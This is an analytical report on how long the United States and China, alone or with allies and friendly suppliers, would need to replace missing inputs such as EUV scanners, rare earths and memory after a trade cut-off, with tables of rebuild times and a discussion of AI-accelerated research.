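In an essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that no country is self-sufficient, but suggests that a government that wanted lasting dominance might still choose to stop trading. In his example, the United States already has more than half of world output when it stops trading, and output in every country falls to a third of its previous level, a figure meant as an illustration rather than an estimate. The United States still has more than half of the total and can outgrow everyone else. If output doubles every year, or eventually every week, the loss doesn't last long.

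This works if growth resumes straight away. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years. It then stays 1.6 years behind where it would have been, a modest delay.

The result is very different if an essential input can't grow. For example, a country might make a third of the AI processors it needs and be unable to add production lines until it learns to build a missing machine, which takes five years. If everything else depends on processors, output falls to a third of its previous level and stays there for five years. The table sets output before the cut-off at 100.

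| Years after the cut-off | Trade continues | One-off loss | Loss and a five-year stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 400 | 133 | 33 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,067 | 33 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 8,533 | 267 |

With the one-off loss, the economy ends up a third of the size it would have been. With the stall, it is 96 times smaller than it would have been. In general, if output falls by a factor of *L* and then stalls for *T* years, and the economy otherwise doubles every *d* years, it ends up smaller by a factor of

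*L* × 2^(*T*/*d*)

The length of the stall therefore matters more than the size of the drop in output. If output fell to a sixth instead of a third, the country would lose one more year of growth, but it would lose eight years if it had to wait that long for a mine.

The example is deliberately harsh. A real country without new AI processors could still build power plants, and many of its robots could run on simpler chips. It could also redesign products to use less of whatever it lacked. Rivals might stall too, and the country would then fall behind only by the difference between its delay and theirs. But Davidson's threefold loss does not include the stall, which is the main danger for a country that lacks a particular machine.

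Davidson considers gradual decoupling especially plausible. A country would keep importing while it built replacements, so its output would grow more slowly than with unrestricted trade but would never fall. In the example above, starting work on the missing machine five years before trade ended would prevent the stall.

The extra cost of replacing imports seems bearable, at least for minerals. The IEA finds that refineries outside today's leading countries cost 20% to over 150% more to build and 50% more to run. But minerals account for so little of the cost of most finished products that tripling the price of rare earths would make a car only 0.1% more expensive.

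A country can replace its imports gradually only if suppliers are willing to keep selling to it. The United States can still buy EUV machines while it tries to develop its own, but China has never been able to buy one. Davidson has in mind a leader that decides to stop trading, but a country can't count on choosing when trade ends, because an embargo or a war could end it much sooner than planned.

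### How long rebuilding has taken

Past projects have taken from about one year to more than thirty. The times below run from the start of either construction or research to the result named, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Project | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber plant at Schkopau, Germany, begun in 1936 | First production | About a year |
| Synthetic rubber plant at Sarnia, Canada, begun in 1942 | First production | Under two years |
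| TSMC's plant in Nanjing, China, begun in 2016 | Volume production | Under two years |
| TSMC's first plant in Phoenix, begun in 2021 | Volume production | About three and a half years |
| Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, begun in 2021 | Volume production | About four years |
| New rare-earth projects outside China | Start of operation | About eight years on average |
| CXMT's memory business, begun in 2016 | First annual profit | Nearly a decade |
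| EUV lithography, first images in the mid-1980s | Volume production of chips | More than thirty years |

American synthetic rubber is the most encouraging case. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. American companies had made only 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941, but in 1945 they were making about 70,000 tons a month, more than the country had used before the war. Annual production doubled almost twelve times in four years.

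When the United States set out to make synthetic rubber, it had nearly everything it needed except the factories. German chemists had already worked out the recipe, an American oil company held rights to it, and rubber companies agreed to share their patents. Domestic oil and grain supplied the raw materials, and American firms could build the reactors. An electrical transformer factory today would start from a fairly similar position, apart from its special steel, but a lithography scanner factory would not.

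Aircraft production also grew as fast as a growth explosion would require. The United States made fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, or five doublings in five years. This was possible partly because its machine-tool makers increased their output roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942. The country now makes less than a tenth of the world's machine tools.

Process skill can sometimes come from a neighbouring field. Before the First World War, the United States bought most of its optical glass from Germany. In 1917, scientists who had studied molten minerals at the Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory began working in American glass plants, and within about a year the plants were supplying most of what the military needed. AI systems that know the published science might help in a similar way, though glass for binoculars tolerates far larger errors than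 an EUV mirror does.

A second country would probably need less time to develop EUV lithography than the original developers did. Researchers in Japan printed the first images, American national laboratories and chipmakers developed the method in the 1990s, and ASML shipped its first test machines in 2006. Volume production began only around 2019. Much of this time was spent on approaches that failed, and a country copying ASML already knows which approach works. Davidson adds that it is hard to stop a rival from reverse-engineering a product.

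Copying foreign chips does not guarantee that a country can replace them quickly. Soviet engineers copied Western chips for decades, but their factories lacked sufficiently pure materials and precise machines, so the copies came late and in small numbers.

TSMC's plants in Nanjing and Phoenix allow a rough comparison of construction times in China and the United States. The Nanjing plant took about half as long, though it was a smaller project with an older process, and the pandemic delayed the Phoenix plant. But in 2023 TSMC also blamed a shortage of workers in Arizona who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Both plants bought their machines abroad, so these construction times apply only when the equipment is for sale.

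The eight-year average for rare earths comes from the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). After mining, rare earths must also be refined and made into magnets. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, planned refineries outside the dominant supplier could handle about two thirds of the ore that mines outside it are expected to produce by 2035, and planned magnet plants only about one third.

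### Older processes and precision machines

The United States seems to have gaps that are easier to fill than China's. Companies elsewhere already separate rare earths, wind transformers, press circuit boards and grind gears, and Americans once led in several of these trades. Some of the methods, such as how to separate neodymium, are in chemistry textbooks. China's worst gaps include EUV mirrors, the best machine-tool controllers and the purest photoresists. Only a handful of companies in the world can make these products, and no textbook explains how Zeiss polishes its mirrors.

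There are important exceptions on both sides. The United States can't make leading-edge scanners either, and it has no large factory for EUV resist. China lacks enough ore for several metals, and engineering skill can't create new deposits.

Recent progress supports the view that the United States can recover older skills. *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, a Mining.com article, reports a Reuters forecast that the country will meet about 95% of its own demand for magnet-making rare earths by 2030 if every project opens on schedule. The forecast probably leaves out the rare earths inside imported goods, since MP Materials' planned magnet output would cover only about a quarter of American needs once those goods are counted.

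A common objection is that the United States no longer has the workers or suppliers to replace its imports quickly. China has about nine times as many manufacturing workers as the United States. Experts cited by Mining.com say that skilled workers are scarce and that equipment is hard to find outside China.

The shortage of workers may be the easier of these to solve if AI guides beginners, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. About 160 million people work in the United States, so moving 8% of them into factories would double the manufacturing workforce. Some jobs, such as winding a large transformer coil, require manual skill that comes with practice, and nobody has run a factory full of beginners this way. But a year or two of guided practice is short compared with the time needed for a mine or a scanner.

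A lack of suppliers is a bigger problem, because instructions can't replace a missing furnace or grinding machine. The nearby suppliers that help China's robot makers would also help the country fill other gaps.

China's record shows that the speed of replacement depends on the type of gap. Goujon and colleagues report that the country depended entirely on foreign memory chips in 2015, and that CXMT now ships ordinary DRAM two to three years behind the leaders. YMTC recovered within a few years after the United States restricted its access to American tools in 2022. Although YMTC could still buy from Japan and the Netherlands, its recovery showed that a manufacturer under pressure can quickly replace a large share of its etching and deposition tools.

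China's progress in lithography has been much slower. SMEE started work on scanners in 2002, but China took more than twenty years to put its first immersion machines into production, even though it had the workers, the money and a broad supplier base throughout. This suggests that rebuilding an American workforce would not by itself produce a scanner, and that China's industrial strengths will not close its hardest gap quickly.

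### What the American lead in computing adds

American companies have most of the world's AI computing power and use part of it to improve AI itself. The best public evidence of the effect is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

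Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

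Doubling the pace of research takes far more than twice the labour because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour. After allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers are getting about ten times as much done, close to the twelvefold gain they report. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI labour explains less than half of the speed-up if Anthropic also expanded the computing power it uses for research, as one would expect.

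Chip plants face a similar limit, but on trial wafers instead of computing power. If trial wafers matter as much as engineering labour and their number stays fixed, ten times the labour speeds up development by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A country without a scanner factory can't buy more scanners the way Anthropic can buy more processors for its experiments.

The American lead in AI would probably grow after a cut-off. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

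labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in 2025. With equal labour, that would make American progress 5^0.45 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. If AI systems did most of the research, labour would also rise with computing power, and American progress could approach five times the Chinese rate. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, according to Goujon and colleagues. A complete cut-off would stop Chinese developers from renting foreign computers and from training on the answers of American models, as they do now.

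It is unclear how much this would help to build a scanner or a refinery. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself considers the link between its benchmarks and broader real-world ability uncertain. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That work should be easier to automate than factory work, because it is done entirely on computers, with fast feedback and plenty of data. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect AI to master physical tasks later than office work, because there are fewer records of how people do physical tasks and new data are expensive to collect.

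The most valuable data also belong to the companies that already know how to do the work. An American AI could learn from the production records of Intel, Micron and Applied Materials, which would help with chips, memory and deposition tools. It would have nothing comparable from Zeiss or Japanese resist makers. A Chinese AI would have records from a much wider range of factories, but few from the most precise ones.

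Some observers expect AI to improve so quickly that these limits will matter less. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further. A superintelligence would still have to wait for wafers, furnaces and concrete, but it might find a way around a missing part, such as a method of printing chips without Zeiss mirrors. This possibility is the strongest reason to think that the American lead in computing could outweigh a shortage of factories.

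### How long the main gaps might last

The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence above and the state of each industry. Each is the number of years from a complete cut-off of imports in late 2026 until the country could make enough of an input to start expanding again. They assume emergency permits, ample money and AI somewhat better than today's, but no superintelligence.

| Missing input | United States | China |
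|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 | Already makes it |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| Photoresist for its best chips | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| Large transformers | 2–4 | Already makes them |
| Precise robot gears and screws | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Heavy rare earths | 3–8 | 1–2 |
| Immersion scanners | 4–8 | 2–5 |
| EUV scanners | 6–12 | 5–10 |

The scanner estimates are the least certain. Insiders give 2030 as the date for the first chips from China's EUV project, but that date depends on continued access to second-hand foreign parts. The United States would have working EUV machines to study, but it would lack the optics and a team that has assembled a whole scanner. Immersion machines are simpler, so both countries could build them sooner.

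Many of these projects could run at the same time, so the total delay would be closer to the time the longest project takes than to the sum of all of them. Getting transformers a year sooner would allow more data centres and factories to connect to the grid, but it would not add any new chip plants. Chip output could not grow until scanners were available. If output then doubled every year, getting scanners in four years instead of eight would leave it 16 times higher than it would otherwise have been.

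## Does the answer change if allies and friendly suppliers count?

In a complete cut-off, both the United States and China would wait longest for EUV lithography scanners. The United States now buys them from an ally, but none of China's friendly suppliers makes them. If both countries could still trade with their allies and friendly suppliers, the United States would recover most of what it lacks in chipmaking, while China would gain mainly ore and fuel.

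### What the allies add

Goujon and colleagues score the other G7+ countries separately from the United States. The scores mostly reflect shares of world supply, so adding the allies' scores to the American ones shows how much the whole bloc makes.

| Layer | Other G7+ | United States with other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
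| Semiconductors | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

In cloud services, AI models and applications, the allies add 0.2 at most.

Counting allies improves the US position most in semiconductors. Together, the United States and its allies supply between 72% and 100% of each of the ten types of chipmaking tool that Goujon and colleagues track, 91% of leading-edge chips and 78% of memory. With its allies, the United States would immediately have EUV scanners, high-bandwidth memory, photoresist and advanced packaging.

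Counting allies and friendly suppliers hardly improves the score for raw materials. For rare earths, the bloc's score of 0.2 corresponds to about 5% of world supply. The United States alone mined about a fifth as much as China in 2025, so the low score must be due more to a lack of refineries and magnet plants than to a lack of mines. The bloc has not been catching up, either. Since 2020, China has accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths.

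The device score includes smartphones and drones, so it understates how strong the allies would be in a growth explosion. For industrial robots alone, the bloc scores 2.5 and China 1.3, largely because of Japanese and European robot makers. Germany, Japan and the United States together make about a third of the world's machine tools, slightly more than China.

The energy score is the hardest to add up because electricity can't be sent across an ocean, although an American company could build a data centre in Japan and use the power there. The allies' factories help more than their power stations, since Japanese and South Korean companies are preparing to make more generators and grid equipment. Even so, Goujon and colleagues expect China to have more electricity available for AI data centres in 2030 than the whole bloc.

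Whether the bloc is ahead of China overall depends on how one combines the eight layers.

| Rule | United States | United States with other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Lowest layer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The bloc leads only on the simple average, which lets strength in chips make up for weakness in minerals.

### Partners also have needs

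Adding up supply flatters the bloc, because each partner also uses minerals, fuel and chips. If two countries have shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of world production and shares *u*₁ and *u*₂ of world use, then

joint coverage = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂)

A partner raises the bloc's coverage of an input only if it covers a larger share of its own needs for that input than the bloc already does. Taiwan raises coverage of AI processors but lowers coverage of fuel, because it imports nearly all of its energy.

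Counting allies would add their natural gas needs to those of the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together import roughly 18 billion cubic feet of liquefied natural gas a day. The United States exports about 15 billion and Australia about 10 billion, so the two could supply all three. But the United States could then no longer redirect all of its exports to its own power plants.

### The smallest set of partners

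The United States would not need the whole bloc. The table lists the partners that matter most and whether others could replace them. The last column is a judgement based on who makes each input today.

| Partner | Main supplies | Could other partners replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography scanners | No |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for the scanners, machine-tool controllers | No |
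| Japan | Photoresist, mask blanks, insulating film, robot gears | No |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, large transformers | Partly |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge processors, advanced packaging, server parts | Partly |
| Australia | Rare-earth ore, bauxite, lithium, nickel | Partly |
| Canada | Heavy crude oil, uranium, aluminium, refined germanium | Partly |
| Mexico | Server assembly, transformers | Mostly |

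An American alliance with the Netherlands alone would get scanners only until ASML ran out of German mirrors and lasers.

South Korea and Taiwan can each partly replace the other. Samsung makes leading-edge processors in South Korea and can package them, and Micron makes memory in Taiwan and Japan. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would give the United States at least one source of every main input to an AI processor. Without Taiwan, however, the United States would lose access to most of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity, so it would need both Taiwan and South Korea to expand its supply quickly.

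Australia is the most useful addition for minerals, but it does not close the refining gap by itself. The Australian company Lynas mines rare earths in Western Australia and separates most of them in Malaysia, which is outside the G7+. In 2025 its Malaysian plant became the first outside China to produce separated dysprosium and terbium commercially. The smallest group of countries that covers all the main gaps, at least in small quantities, is therefore probably the five chipmaking partners plus Australia and Malaysia.

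Counting Canada and Mexico would mainly add volume. Canada already supplies many of the minerals and much of the heavy crude oil that the United States imports. Mexico's assembly plants are convenient but not unique. South Korea and Japan also make large transformers.

Some shortages would remain even if supplies from all eight partners and Malaysia counted. Together they make only a small fraction of the magnets, battery-grade graphite and new gallium that China makes. The gallium shortage could be the quickest to fix because the amounts involved are small. Alcoa and its partners plan to build a plant at an Australian alumina refinery that would recover about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, roughly five times what the United States uses. The magnet shortage would take longer to fix, and it would limit production of robots more than chipmaking tools because toolmakers need far fewer magnets.

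Allies and friendly suppliers would shorten the wait for heavy rare earths. The United States could need three to eight years on its own, but a reasonable guess is two to five years with ore from Australia and a working refinery in Malaysia.

### What the new agreements have delivered

The US government has been trying to organise these suppliers since December 2025 through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Japan, South Korea and Australia were founding members. The Netherlands and Germany joined in June 2026, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs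 Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Taiwan and Canada attended the Pax Silica launch only as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The members listed that June in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) do not include Taiwan, Canada or Mexico. TSMC has invested in Arizona even though Taiwan is not on the list, so membership is a poor guide to what a partner supplies.

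In November 2026, the United States and nine other members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists only three of the eight partners in the table among the signatories: Japan, South Korea and Australia. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and secure industrial hubs, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

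Pax Silica has produced little that a factory could use. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times (2026), in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found no confirmed recipient for a grant of up to $50 million to check cargo with AI, starting in Panama. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that an industrial hub in the Philippines, about the size of 3,000 football fields, was still a proposal in November and that tens of thousands of people were protesting against it.

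The sums are also small. If the government spent all $250 million, the total would be less than 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

Separate mineral deals are more concrete, but most are at an early stage:

- **Ukraine.** The United States and Ukraine agreed on a joint investment fund in April 2025. The Straits Times' *US-Ukraine investment fund seals first critical minerals deal* (2026) reports that the fund made its first minerals investment in October 2026, about $30 million for early-stage mining projects.
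- **Australia.** The government conditionally approved A$180 million (US$126 million) for a rare-earth project owned by Astron and the American company Energy Fuels, according to McClelland (2026), in *Australia to fund rare earths project with A$180M*. Energy Fuels has a refinery in Utah, so the project could connect Australian ore to American processing.
- **Canada.** In July 2026 Canada launched a $2 billion fund for critical minerals, as Northey and Lum (2026), in *Canada launches $2B minerals fund, inks deal with mining company*, report.
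- **Project Vault.** The commodities trader Mercuria pledged $500 million to this American minerals stockpile in September 2026, according to Mishra (2026), in *Mercuria pledges $500m to Project Vault minerals initiative*.

None of these arrangements appears to have added much physical supply by early December 2026. The largest additions have come from companies that started building before Pax Silica existed, such as TSMC in Phoenix and the wafer maker GlobalWafers in Texas.

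### What China's friends could supply

China's friendly suppliers are strongest in ores and fuels. The table covers the main ones and the shortages they would ease.

| Supplier | Main supplies | What would remain short |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Oil, gas, coal, helium, nickel, platinum metals | Some diesel |
| Kazakhstan | Uranium, chromium, copper | Some chromium and copper |
| Myanmar | Heavy rare earths | Little |
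| Indonesia | Nickel | Little |
| Congo | Cobalt, copper | Some copper |
| Guinea | Bauxite, iron ore | Most iron ore |
| South Africa and Zimbabwe | Chromium, platinum | Little |

Russia would help China most, because China would run short of diesel first. Russia sells China about 2 million barrels of crude oil a day. If refiners turned half of that into diesel, China's diesel supply would rise from about 2 million to 3 million barrels a day, still below its normal use of nearly 4 million. Russia and Central Asia also supply about half of China's imported gas.

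China would still be short of iron ore, since most of its imports come from Australia and Brazil. Guinea's new Simandou mines are designed to produce about 120 million tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of what China imports. Counting Brazil as a friendly supplier would make a much larger difference.

China could manage without Myanmar's heavy rare earths and Congo's cobalt. Russia and Kazakhstan, which both border China, could supply at least part of the oil, gas, uranium, chromium, nickel and platinum it lacks. Supplies from a few neighbours would therefore prevent many of the worst shortages of raw materials.

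None of this would help China build a lithography scanner. Russia's first home-made machine, announced in 2025, prints features of about 350 nanometres, far coarser than China's own machines can print. No country in the table makes high-bandwidth memory or advanced photoresist either. To fill its chipmaking gaps quickly, China would need the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, which the United States also can't replace.

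### Country, bloc or neither?

Goujon and colleagues argue that only China has a credible path to high self-sufficiency alone, and that the United States can match it only as part of a coalition. China already produces something in every layer and has built missing industries before, such as memory. The argument for a coalition is mainly about scale. Companies need large sales to pay for research and new factories, China is pushing foreign suppliers out of its own market, and no single Western market is big enough to replace it. Rhodium forecasts that China's consumption will grow by twice as much as America's between 2025 and 2035.

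China's path still depends on EUV, and Rhodium's scenarios leave unclear whether China will get it. In the worst scenario for the United States, the main text has China achieving EUV-class technology by 2035, but an appendix assumes that the lack of EUV still holds China back. The point about sales is also weaker in a growth explosion, because factories would have more orders than they could fill. A coalition would still be valuable for its members' production, but their purchases would matter less.

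Others treat the bloc as the natural unit of comparison. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* says that no country can secure the whole AI supply chain alone, "not even the United States", and that Washington can draw on each partner's strengths. Davidson's growth model supports this view, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. They also lead China on the simple average of the Rhodium scores.

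But much of that output consists of services, which can't be used to build robots, and the bloc's supply of refined minerals is very small. Diversification will probably be slow. Even in the bloc's best scenario, Goujon and colleagues give it only 1.3 for raw materials in 2035, or about a third of world supply, compared with 2.5 for China.

A more sceptical view is that neither side is close to self-sufficiency, even with its allies and friendly suppliers. According to the oiip study, almost no state can become completely self-sufficient, and the same reasoning applies to blocs. The American bloc would run short of magnets and battery materials, and China and its friends would run short of lithography scanners. Either shortage would get worse if demand doubled every year.

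This view is right about the present, but expanding a small industry is a different problem from building one that doesn't exist. A bloc that makes 5% of the world's rare earths and needs 40% has to increase its output eightfold, using methods its companies already know, whereas China has no working EUV production line to expand. The American side therefore has the easier gap to fill when friendly suppliers are included, although China could narrow the difference by expanding 7nm production with its own immersion scanners.
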